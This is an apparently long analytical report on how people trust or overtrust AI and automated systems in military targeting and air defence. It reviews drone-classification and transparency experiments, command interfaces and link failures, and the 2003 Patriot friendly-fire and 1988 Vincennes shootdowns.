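In the aircraft experiments, people always answered before they saw the advice, but a drone operator may see the software's classification at the same moment as the object. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, studied the second situation with 17 people who wore virtual-reality headsets and watched the ground from a simulated drone in poor light. Each time an object came into view, they had 2.5 seconds to classify it as a target or a non-target. A marker over the object turned red if the AI classified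 it as a target and blue if not.

In half the blocks, the colour appeared at once and was right 78% of the time. In the others, it appeared after roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. The last row below combines the reported figures, assuming the AI was right as often as the researchers programmed it to be.

| | Fast advice | Slow advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 78% | 90% |
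| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| People's accuracy overall | 79% | 87% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice produces "blind compliance", while a delay gives people time to form their own view and notice when the advice conflicts with it. Their experiment can't isolate the effect of speed, because the slow advice was also more accurate. Greater accuracy alone would probably have made people rely on the slow advice more, so it does not easily explain why they resisted its errors better. A simpler possibility is that some people, told to answer as quickly as possible, pressed the button before the slow advice appeared, so its errors couldn't mislead them.

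However, people improved on the AI's accuracy only when its advice was fast. They were about one percentage point more accurate than the AI alone with fast advice, and nearly three points less accurate with slow advice. They caught a larger share of the slow AI's errors, but the slow AI made fewer errors, and people also overruled some of its correct answers.

The researchers also combined separate participants' answers into simulated teams of eight. These teams always reached the right answer when the slow advice was wrong, but only 74% of the time when the fast advice was wrong. The instant colour of the fast advice seems to have pushed many people into the same mistake, so adding more people helped less. All the simulated teams drew on the same 17 people, who never worked together, so the result is weak evidence of how a real crew would discuss a disagreement.

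### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people different tasks and measured different things.

| Experiment | Participants | Answered before seeing the advice? | Able to check it? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 students and online adults | Yes | No, only from memory | Changed most answers that the robot contradicted |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | Yes | In the easier rounds | Changed nearly half of contradicted answers |
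| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Yes | Yes, in the rounds counted | Followed about 8% of wrong advice |
| Baker and colleagues | 17 adults | Not with fast advice | Yes, briefly and in poor light | Were right half the time when fast advice was wrong |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | No, they judged a proposed strike | Better with explanations | Preferred human sources to software |

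The cadets could check the advice more easily than Holbrook's participants could, which probably explains much of the contrast between the two groups. Once the symbol had gone from the photograph, Holbrook's participants had only a hazy memory to compare with the robot's confidently worded advice. The cadets could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. An officer who sees only a blurred shape inside a box drawn by software is more like Holbrook's participants, and an officer with clear video is more like the cadets.

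Skill also affects how often people change their answers after AI advice. In the nine-country experiment, people who had got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with perfect scores. Practice with feedback improves people's first answers and gives them a realistic idea of how good those answers are. Holbrook's participants had one practice trial, in which the robot always agreed with them.

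A common proposal is to make people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants did so and still deferred to the machine most of the time, so the measure offers little protection to someone who is unsure. It does record how often the machine changed a person's mind, which an employer could check for signs of overreliance. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing advice only on request. Such measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but nobody has established that they would do the same for decisions to kill.

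Participants in two studies gave the machine less weight when following it meant killing someone they might otherwise have spared. The Israeli participants were especially reluctant to rely on software when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse their answer when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. Officers may therefore be less likely to resist a wrong recommendation to hold fire than a wrong recommendation to strike.

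The role of time pressure is less clear. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked and still deferred to the robot, so people don't need to be in a hurry to overtrust a machine. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time limits with better-hidden features, so we can't attribute the increase to time pressure alone.

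The findings of overtrust and aversion conflict less than they appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. Holbrook and colleagues compared people's reliance on a robot with how much reliance was warranted, which was none. *Black Box Warfare* compared reliance on software with reliance on human officers. A soldier could prefer a human source and still trust the software too much. The choice of comparison also mattered in Horowitz and Kahn's results, where people followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested AI, but a half-trained AI more often than a half-trained human.

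### How far the experiments apply to combat

All the participants knew that their decisions could not kill anyone. The cadets typically finished their survey in 12 minutes, for a small amount of course credit. The University of Haifa describes the project behind *Black Box Warfare* as an experimental survey with simulated decisions (University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*). Real consequences could make an officer more cautious, while exhaustion, anger or a commander demanding more targets could make the officer less cautious. The experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

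These experiments also gave people little time to get used to a good system. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, and an army would presumably not adopt software that bad. Automation that is steadily reliable may make people less careful, as in the 1993 flight simulation. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation-bias errors when accuracy was consistently high. An officer who has seen the software be right for six months may rely on it far more than a cadet who has just started using it. The low error rate at West Point is therefore best treated as a baseline for new users.

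The aircraft experiments measured only errors of commission. Participants had no chance to notice something that the adviser had failed to mention, so the experiments did not test whether an officer would overlook a school that the system had not flagged.

In a real force, how much people rely on a machine also depends partly on their orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A sceptical officer might then approve a proposal that they would have rejected in an experiment. Training the officer to resist automation bias would not correct this, because the fault would lie with whoever wrote the procedure.

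Calibrating trust in combat also depends on learning afterwards whether the human or the software was right. Holbrook and colleagues warn that this becomes difficult when officials presume that people killed in strikes were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. Almost every approved target then counts as a success, and an officer's trust will grow whether or not the software is accurate. To give officers better feedback, a force would have to investigate a sample of strikes independently and tell them the results, including which of the proposals they approved were wrong.

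## Communication: what the machine shows and what the human can tell it

People can match their trust to a system's reliability only if they have some evidence of that reliability, and during an attack most of that evidence comes from a screen. If targeting software displays only the word "truck", an officer can't tell whether the label is based on the vehicle's outline or on how often trucks use that road. The officer also needs a way to give the software information, such as that a bus takes the same road every hour. Puscas (2022) stresses in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that interfaces matter most for remotely controlled systems, because the operator perceives the machine only through them.

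### Plans, reasons and predictions

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what an autonomous system should show its operator. They adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

- At level 1, the system shows its current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
- At level 2, it shows its reasons, including the constraints it took into account.
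- At level 3, it shows what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain these predictions are.

A drone looking for a missile launcher might show that it plans to fly up the northern valley (level 1) because the southern one has a radar (level 2). It might also show that it should arrive in 12 minutes and will probably have enough fuel to return, but that the wind forecast is old (level 3).

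Each level in Endsley's model builds on the one before, but a display can skip a level. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. They also don't expect transparency to always increase trust, because operators should trust a system less when the display shows that the system is unreliable.

### A test with unmanned vehicles

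Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model on students who played operators of several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, a planning program recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. The program was wrong in three missions out of eight because it did not account for outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. The operators received this information in messages, so they could catch the error by comparing the plan with them.

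Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plan. The second added the program's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage, in text and a chart. The third also marked what the program was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the rates for the second and third displays and their improvement over the first. The first column below is calculated from those figures, and the third and fourth rows are calculated from the rates.

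| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct recommendations | About 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected wrong recommendations | About 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Right decisions overall | About 68% | About 80% | About 86% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | About 0.8 | About 1.6 | About 2.1 |
| Workload | No difference between displays | No difference | No difference |
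| Response time | No difference between displays | No difference | No difference |

The extra information helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, rather than simply making them more suspicious. Showing uncertainty raised the rate of correct decisions by 14 percentage points when the recommendation was wrong and by 2 points when it was right. The program alone would have been right in 62.5% of missions, and the operators did better than that whichever display they used.

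According to Bhaskara, the supporting information on the screen was always accurate, even when the program's recommendations were wrong. This made the experiment favourable to transparency, because software that mistakes a bus for a truck might also give false reasons, such as a cargo bed that isn't there. The experiment does not show whether operators would notice such errors.

### When more information makes things worse

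Other tests, before and after Mercado and colleagues' study, found drawbacks to giving people more information that theirs did not. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several of them. Stowers and colleagues repeated the vehicle experiment with a revised display and again found that people made the best decisions when they had the most information, but this time people took longer to decide. In an earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2014), people classified targets with the help of software. Information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved their classifications but slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

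Extra information takes time to read, which slows decisions. One explanation in Stowers and colleagues' test was 24 words long, which takes six seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. The people who identified aircraft in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment had seven or ten seconds for the whole decision. An officer with 200 proposals to review would spend 20 minutes reading explanations of that length. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that researchers had not yet tested whether time pressure cancels the benefit of transparency.

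Extra information can also fail to help. In an experiment with a robotic "mule" that carries supplies for soldiers, people understood its behaviour best when the display included its predictions, and adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement. This differs from Mercado and colleagues' result, perhaps because their participants had to choose between two plans, while people in the mule experiment only had to follow what the robot was doing.

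Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied how showing people a program's reasons affects their complacency. The 2018 review describes two related experiments in which people guided a convoy while a program recommended route changes. In the first, one group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason such as "dense fog", and a third saw the reason and the age of the fog report, such as one hour. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they saw the reason. When they also saw the report's age, this benefit disappeared and they said they trusted the program more.

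It is hard to know what an hour-old report means for a route the convoy has not reached yet, although knowing the report's age should help, because fog may clear within an hour. The extra detail may have made the recommendation look better supported without making it easier to check. In the second experiment, participants had more information about both routes, and the program's reasons no longer helped much. Participants whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to complacency did worse than the others when the program gave its reasons, but not when it gave none.

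In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations made Israeli military personnel more willing to act on software's advice, which is dangerous if the advice and the explanation are both wrong. An explanation is most useful when it points to something an officer can check in a few seconds, like the part of the image that led the software to label a vehicle "truck". A fluent paragraph about why the vehicle is probably military takes longer to read and gives the officer less to compare with the image.

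### Labels on a gunner's screen

*Vision AI* is software that draws boxes around people and objects in a video and labels them. Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra ran a pilot study in 2023 on how such labels affect decisions to shoot, and concluded that they needed a more tightly controlled experiment. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the follow-up. It was a choice experiment, a method from marketing research that varies several features of a situation to estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

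Cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy played gunners using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues 500 metres away. In each 20-second clip, a stranger approached and produced an object, either a rifle or a camera in one series of clips and a gun or a phone in the other. The stranger's clothing or sex also varied, and the labels on the screen were correct, incorrect or absent. The cadets were allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent, so the researchers counted it as correct to shoot only the strangers with weapons.

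Each participant watched 12 of the 24 clips. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage. When the labels made no difference, the researchers suspected the objects were too easy to see, so they showed darker, blurred clips to another 27 cadets.

| Labels on the screen | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
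| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The labels did not improve decisions, and the incorrect ones did not make them significantly worse. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues present these figures as results for the rifle-and-camera clips, but the figures average out to the accuracy for all clips, so they probably cover both series. The samples were also small, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference between two kinds of label of about 8 percentage points in the clear footage, or 12 in the blurred footage.

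What the stranger held mattered far more. When clear footage showed someone in military clothing with an incorrect label, a cadet had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if the person held a rifle but only a 32% chance if the person held a camera, according to the statistical model, so about two-thirds of cadets would have shot the person with the camera. The researchers chose an oddly shaped camera because soldiers and software both meet unfamiliar objects in war. A correct label should be especially valuable in such a case, but the model can't show whether labels helped with the camera in particular, because it gave labels the same effect whatever the person held.

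Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting. They report that in clear footage the cadets were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% when they should have shot. The first figure can't be right if most cadets shot the person with the camera. The numbers make sense if 96% of the decisions to hold fire and 69% of the decisions to shoot were correct. The cadets would then have fired in about two-thirds of the clips, although only half showed a weapon, which suggests that they were too quick to shoot.

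Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets ignored the labels because the briefing had warned that the labels could be wrong, and because people prefer what they see for themselves. Many cadets also said that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The cadets had up to 20 seconds to look. In Baker, Hinton and colleagues' drone experiment, people had 2.5 seconds in poor light, and were right only half the time when an instant coloured marker was wrong. Labels may therefore have more influence when people have little time to check them.

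In the transparency model's terms, a label is a conclusion without reasons or uncertainty. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues propose that future experiments display the software's confidence and use labels that are right 80% of the time. If people can see which labels are doubtful, one mistake may not lead them to dismiss the rest.

### Calling a play

An operator who can see why a plan is wrong also needs a way to correct it. The 2018 review gives the example of a program that plans around three constraints when the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them is unimportant. The operator could steer every vehicle by hand, but would then have no attention left for anything else.

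Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, proposed a middle course modelled on team sports. A team rehearses a set of plays, so that a captain can start a complicated manoeuvre by calling its name. In Miller's "playbook" approach, the operator and the software share a similar set of plans, and the operator can add as much detail as time allows. To have drones watch a bridge, an operator could give several kinds of instruction:

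- a goal, such as knowing at all times what is crossing the bridge
- a play, such as "continuous watch", in which two drones take turns
- a constraint, such as using only the quietest drones
- a prohibition, such as never flying over the hospital
- a priority, such as staying hidden even if the drones arrive later

The software fills in the rest and reports if it can't satisfy all the instructions. A busy operator can just call the play, while one with more time can specify the route. The operator therefore chooses how much to automate for each task instead of accepting one level for the whole system. The OFFSET swarm commanders worked similarly, selecting tactics for dozens of robots at once. A US Department of Defense project called IMPACT also used plays, and let operators change a plan's constraints and ask for more of its rationale.

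Plays have two main weaknesses. A situation may arise that none of them covers, and the operator and the software may understand the same instruction differently. "Hold", for example, could mean "circle here" or "don't fire". Letting operators type instructions in their own words solves the first problem and has become much more practical with language models, but it leaves more room for misunderstanding.

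Confirming an order reduces this risk, which is why pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers. A drone that returns the words "avoid the hospital" has confirmed only that the message arrived. If it draws the forbidden zone on a map, the operator may notice that the zone surrounds the hospital's old address. The operator then needs a second message when the drone has carried out the order. It makes sense for the drone to wait for approval of each interpretation before an attack, but it should obey an order to abort at once and confirm afterwards.

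### A model of learning in both directions

*AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) cites an earlier framework for teams of humans and autonomous systems that requires transparency, two-way communication and authority directed by the operator. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a mathematical model of such a team in which the human and the AI also learn from each other.

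The model tracks six quantities over time: the human's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the human's trust, the AI's authority and the human's mental workload. Feedback runs both ways. The AI's explanations add to the human's expertise, and the human's corrections add to the AI's competence. The AI's authority is adjustable. It rises with trust and shared awareness and falls with uncertainty about the environment. With the values that Maathuis and Cools chose, the rule is

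change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

They tried the model on one hypothetical cyberattack, which would disable a coastal city's air defences for an hour so that aircraft could get through. The attack might also cut hospital data links. The human and the AI jointly assess proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In the simulation, both learned during the first 30 minutes and the AI's authority grew. Trust then collapsed, and the AI lost its authority. The proportionality score was positive for only 44% of the planning period, so the team would have had to delay, change or abandon the attack.

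This test was a computer simulation with no human participants, and it relied on the model's own assumptions, some of which are questionable. The military advantage in the model depends partly on how much authority the AI has, though the value of disabling an air defence doesn't depend on who planned the attack. Authority is also supposed to fall whenever uncertainty jumps. But at the start, trust is 0.40, shared awareness 0.25 and uncertainty 0.35, which the rule weights as 0.18 + 0.09 − 0.09 = 0.18, so authority rises. By this rule alone, uncertainty would have to triple to stop it rising. High trust can therefore keep the AI's authority rising in conditions where a person ought to take back control.

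There is less evidence from real teams. Maathuis and Cools cite a 2025 experiment in which people worked with robots on a simulated search and rescue task. Exercises designed to promote learning improved people's understanding of their robot partner, but this did not necessarily make the team perform better.

### When the link is slow, narrow or cut

Delay, narrow bandwidth and jamming affect the two directions differently. With a delay, the operator sees out-of-date video and the machine receives orders based on it. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel from the ground to a geostationary satellite and back down. Video and the operator's reply each make this trip, and processing the video can add a second or more. If the total delay is two seconds, a car at 50 km/h moves 28 metres between the camera recording it and the drone receiving an order, even if the operator reacts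 instantly. People who steer by hand over a delayed link tend to overcorrect, or to make a small movement and wait to see the result. Delay causes fewer problems when the operator calls a play (a preset task), because the machine makes the quick adjustments itself.

Narrow bandwidth mainly restricts what the machine can show, since orders take up far less data than video. Over a one-megabit-per-second link, a one-megabyte photograph takes eight seconds to arrive, while the word "truck" takes a tiny fraction of a second. When the link gets worse, the software's conclusion still reaches the operator, but the evidence for it may not. A designer can reduce this problem by having the machine send a small, sharp image of the target and the software's confidence score instead of poor video of the whole scene.

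Jamming drowns out a signal at the receiver. A drone over enemy territory may be close to a jammer while its operator is far from it, so the drone may not receive orders even though the operator still receives its video. The operator could then watch a mistake happen without being able to stop it. Jamming near the operator can instead block the video and the drone's confirmations while orders still get through.

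Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do if it loses contact with its operator. If it stops, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it continues, it may attack something the operator would have told it to spare. The timing of the failure also matters. A missile already heading for an approved target is carrying out a person's decision, but a drone that is still searching would have to choose a target itself, which puts the human out of the loop.

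If the link fails after a human has approved a target, whether the machine should stop or continue the attack depends largely on how long the approval stays valid. Suppose there is a 1% chance each minute of something making the attack wrong, such as a bus stopping beside the target. If the link fails five seconds before impact, the chance of such a change is less than 0.1%, and stopping is better only if a wrong strike is more than about 1,200 times as bad as losing a justified one. Over 20 minutes, the chance rises to 18%, and stopping is better if a wrong strike is more than about 4.5 times as bad.

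A weapon can therefore continue for a limited time and then break off. If a wrong strike is 50 times as bad as a lost one, the limit in this example is about two minutes. The calculation assumes that contact is lost by chance, but an enemy may start jamming just when it moves the target or brings in a decoy. The approval is then more likely to be out of date, so the limit should be shorter. Breaking off also has to be physically possible. A drone can circle or fly home, but a missile in its last seconds of flight may have nowhere safe to divert to.

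## Veto: stopping a weapon that engages by itself

A crew defending a base against an incoming missile may have less than a minute to respond, which can be too little time for a person to approve the response. Some air-defence systems therefore put the human on the loop with only a veto, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale.

The American Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, can operate with approval or veto. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system holds fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years when he wrote the report.

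In automatic mode, an engagement goes roughly like this:

1. *Detection.* The radar picks up an object.
2. *Tracking.* The computer joins successive radar readings into a track, with a height, speed and direction.
3. *Classification.* The computer compares the track with stored criteria and labels it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. It also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically.
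4. *Engagement decision.* The computer selects the track as a target.
5. *Veto window.* The operator can stop the engagement.
6. *Launch.* An interceptor flies towards the target. A Patriot operator can still abort it in flight.

### Ten seconds for the person

In a hypothetical example, a radar detects a missile 40 kilometres away, flying straight at it at 1,000 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 40 seconds. If the computer needs 15 seconds to classify it and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it, the person has 10 seconds:

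time for the person = distance ÷ speed − classification time − interception time

Small changes to the example can use up all of that time.

| Situation | Time left for the person |
|---|---|
| Original example | 10 seconds |
| The interceptor must hit the missile at least 5 km away | 5 seconds |
| The radar detects the missile at 30 km | None |
| The missile flies at 1,500 metres a second | None: the defence is 3 seconds too slow |
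| The radar detects the missile at 80 km | 50 seconds |

In those 10 seconds the operator has to complete every step from noticing the track to pressing the right control. Aborting the interceptor in flight could still save a friendly aircraft, so the operator has up to 25 seconds to prevent a wrong hit. But if the computer holds fire for the whole 10 seconds, there is no time for another shot after a miss.

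### The Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and, by mistake, on two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly towards them. The system sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

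The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery could query aircraft in an encrypted IFF mode but lacked the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

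The crew knew little beyond what their own radar showed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide, and the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when it was classified as a missile. The crew might have had time to call the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

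The British summary also says that the crew launched the missile, which sounds more like approval than a failure to veto. Either way, their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. American investigators found that the crew followed the rules of engagement and were not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

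### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official inquiry into the downing of Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 on 2 April. White was flying back to his aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile. The battalion's command centre also designated the track a missile, and seconds later a battery nearer the front did the same. Each report made the other crews more confident, but the reports were not independent, because the same kind of system had produced them all and each crew heard that others agreed.

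Hawley writes that radar interference had created a false track and there was no missile. The tactical director at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which he did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker, found White's aircraft and destroyed it.

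The official summary says instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley had read the inquiry documents and interviewed people familiar with the case, and his account explains how a precaution led to the launch. With the launchers on standby, the system could not fire until a person acted. That action resembled approval, but the person who took it did not realise that he was approving anything.

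An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board already knew how the engagement had ended. Central Command later announced that no one would face discipline.

### Why the crews trusted the computer

Hawley traces the problem to the design of the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, where objects are much easier to mistake for one another. Its automatic mode was also mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement.

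When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using automatic mode. That guidance changed after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified objects, but the crews' training did not include this information. The Army also shortened training and put less experienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

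The Army's own board criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the crew can veto its actions. He had warned the Army about automatic operation in a 1992 paper, so he had some reason to see the accidents as confirmation. But the British inquiry also blamed training and firing doctrine. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software.

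The Defense Science Board also pointed out that real targets were rare. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were mistakes, or 18%. Measured per sortie, the error rate was one in 20,500, which makes the system look extremely reliable. But a crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often a "missile" label is wrong, which the rate per sortie does not measure.

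### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since there is often no time to ask permission to fire at a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was protecting, so the restriction did no harm that time. Similar limits were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

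The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links for battalion command centres and software that better identifies and classifies objects. The Army also began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications.

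These changes did not solve the problem. The Army tested the new software with a larger command post because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage engagements. Hawley reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script, and that training was still too short.

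### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had to order the launch, so a human was in the loop. After learning of the aircraft, he had less than five minutes to decide.

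The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers and displays. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the findings of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He wrote that Aegis had collected accurate data but could not identify an aircraft's type, which was "still a matter for human judgment". Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner, which the investigation does not support.

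| | What the ship's systems showed | What the crew concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | No identification | An F-14 fighter |
| IFF signals | A code that civilian aircraft use and, at least once, a military code | The approaching aircraft had sent the military code |
| Height | Climbing, above 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending, according to reports in the last half minute before the order to fire |
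| Position | In a civilian air corridor, 3 to 4 miles from its centre line | Unusually far from the centre line for an airliner |

The military code probably came from another aircraft at the airport. An operator had set the equipment to receive signals from that area, and the setting did not automatically follow the Airbus as it flew away. The civilian code did not rule out a military aircraft, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used it too.

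The investigation could not explain why the crew reported a descent. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, writes that the computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

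Crowe doubted that the altitude error was decisive, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. But he had a stake in the question, because he had initially told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts those claims with the investigation's findings.

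The crew therefore acted against correct altitude data without knowingly overruling the computer. They misread the data, or asked the computer about the wrong track, during a gun battle in which the ship was turning so sharply that loose objects flew around the control room. Crowe recommended that the main display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that a senior officer confirm any important report that arrived just before firing.

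David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner because it was climbing steadily and gave off no signals typical of an F-14. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information.

More doubt about the computer's label could have saved both aircraft in 2003, but a crew that doubted every label might also have let some of the nine real missiles through. More trust in the altitude data might have helped the Vincennes crew, but more trust in the military code would have made their mistake worse. Carlson's trust in another ship's equipment kept a correct judgment from reaching the captain. So neither trust nor doubt is a general remedy. In each case the crew needed a way to check the specific claim that the decision to fire depended on, such as a call to someone with a different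 view of the sky.

### The case for automatic defence

If 20 missiles arrive together and an operator has 10 seconds in all, that leaves half a second for each. Hawley, despite his criticisms, accepts that defence against such an attack requires a high level of automation. He warns that operators who trust the system too little can hold it back when it needs to act quickly. Friendly fire can also happen under human control. In the same war, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one, though nobody was hurt.

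Veto and approval also fail differently when the operator is too slow. Suppose the computer labels 11 tracks as missiles, of which nine are missiles and two are friendly aircraft, as in 2003. The operator runs out of time in three cases out of ten and otherwise decides correctly. If the system needs approval, it fails to fire on an average of 2.7 missiles. If the operator has only a veto, the system fires on all nine missiles but also on an average of 0.6 friendly aircraft. Veto is the better choice unless firing on a friendly aircraft is more than 4.5 times as bad as failing to fire on a missile.

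The result changes if only one of the 11 tracks is a missile. Approval then leaves an average of 0.3 missiles unopposed, whereas veto leads the system to fire on three friendly aircraft. Veto is better only if leaving a missile unopposed is more than ten times as bad as firing on a friendly aircraft. Automatic mode therefore makes much more sense during an actual attack than on a quiet day in busy airspace.

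### Is a veto of a few seconds real?

An operator with only a few seconds to decide may exercise no judgment at all. ARI, an American policy group, argued in April 2026 that short decision times and automation bias turn the operator's supervision into rubber-stamping. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems, which are the most likely to leave a person less than five seconds.

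A minimum time also doesn't ensure that the person uses it well. By the British figure, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had 12 times as long as ARI proposes. Hawley writes that officials have confidently claimed "positive human control" over air defences even when this meant little more than having someone at the console.

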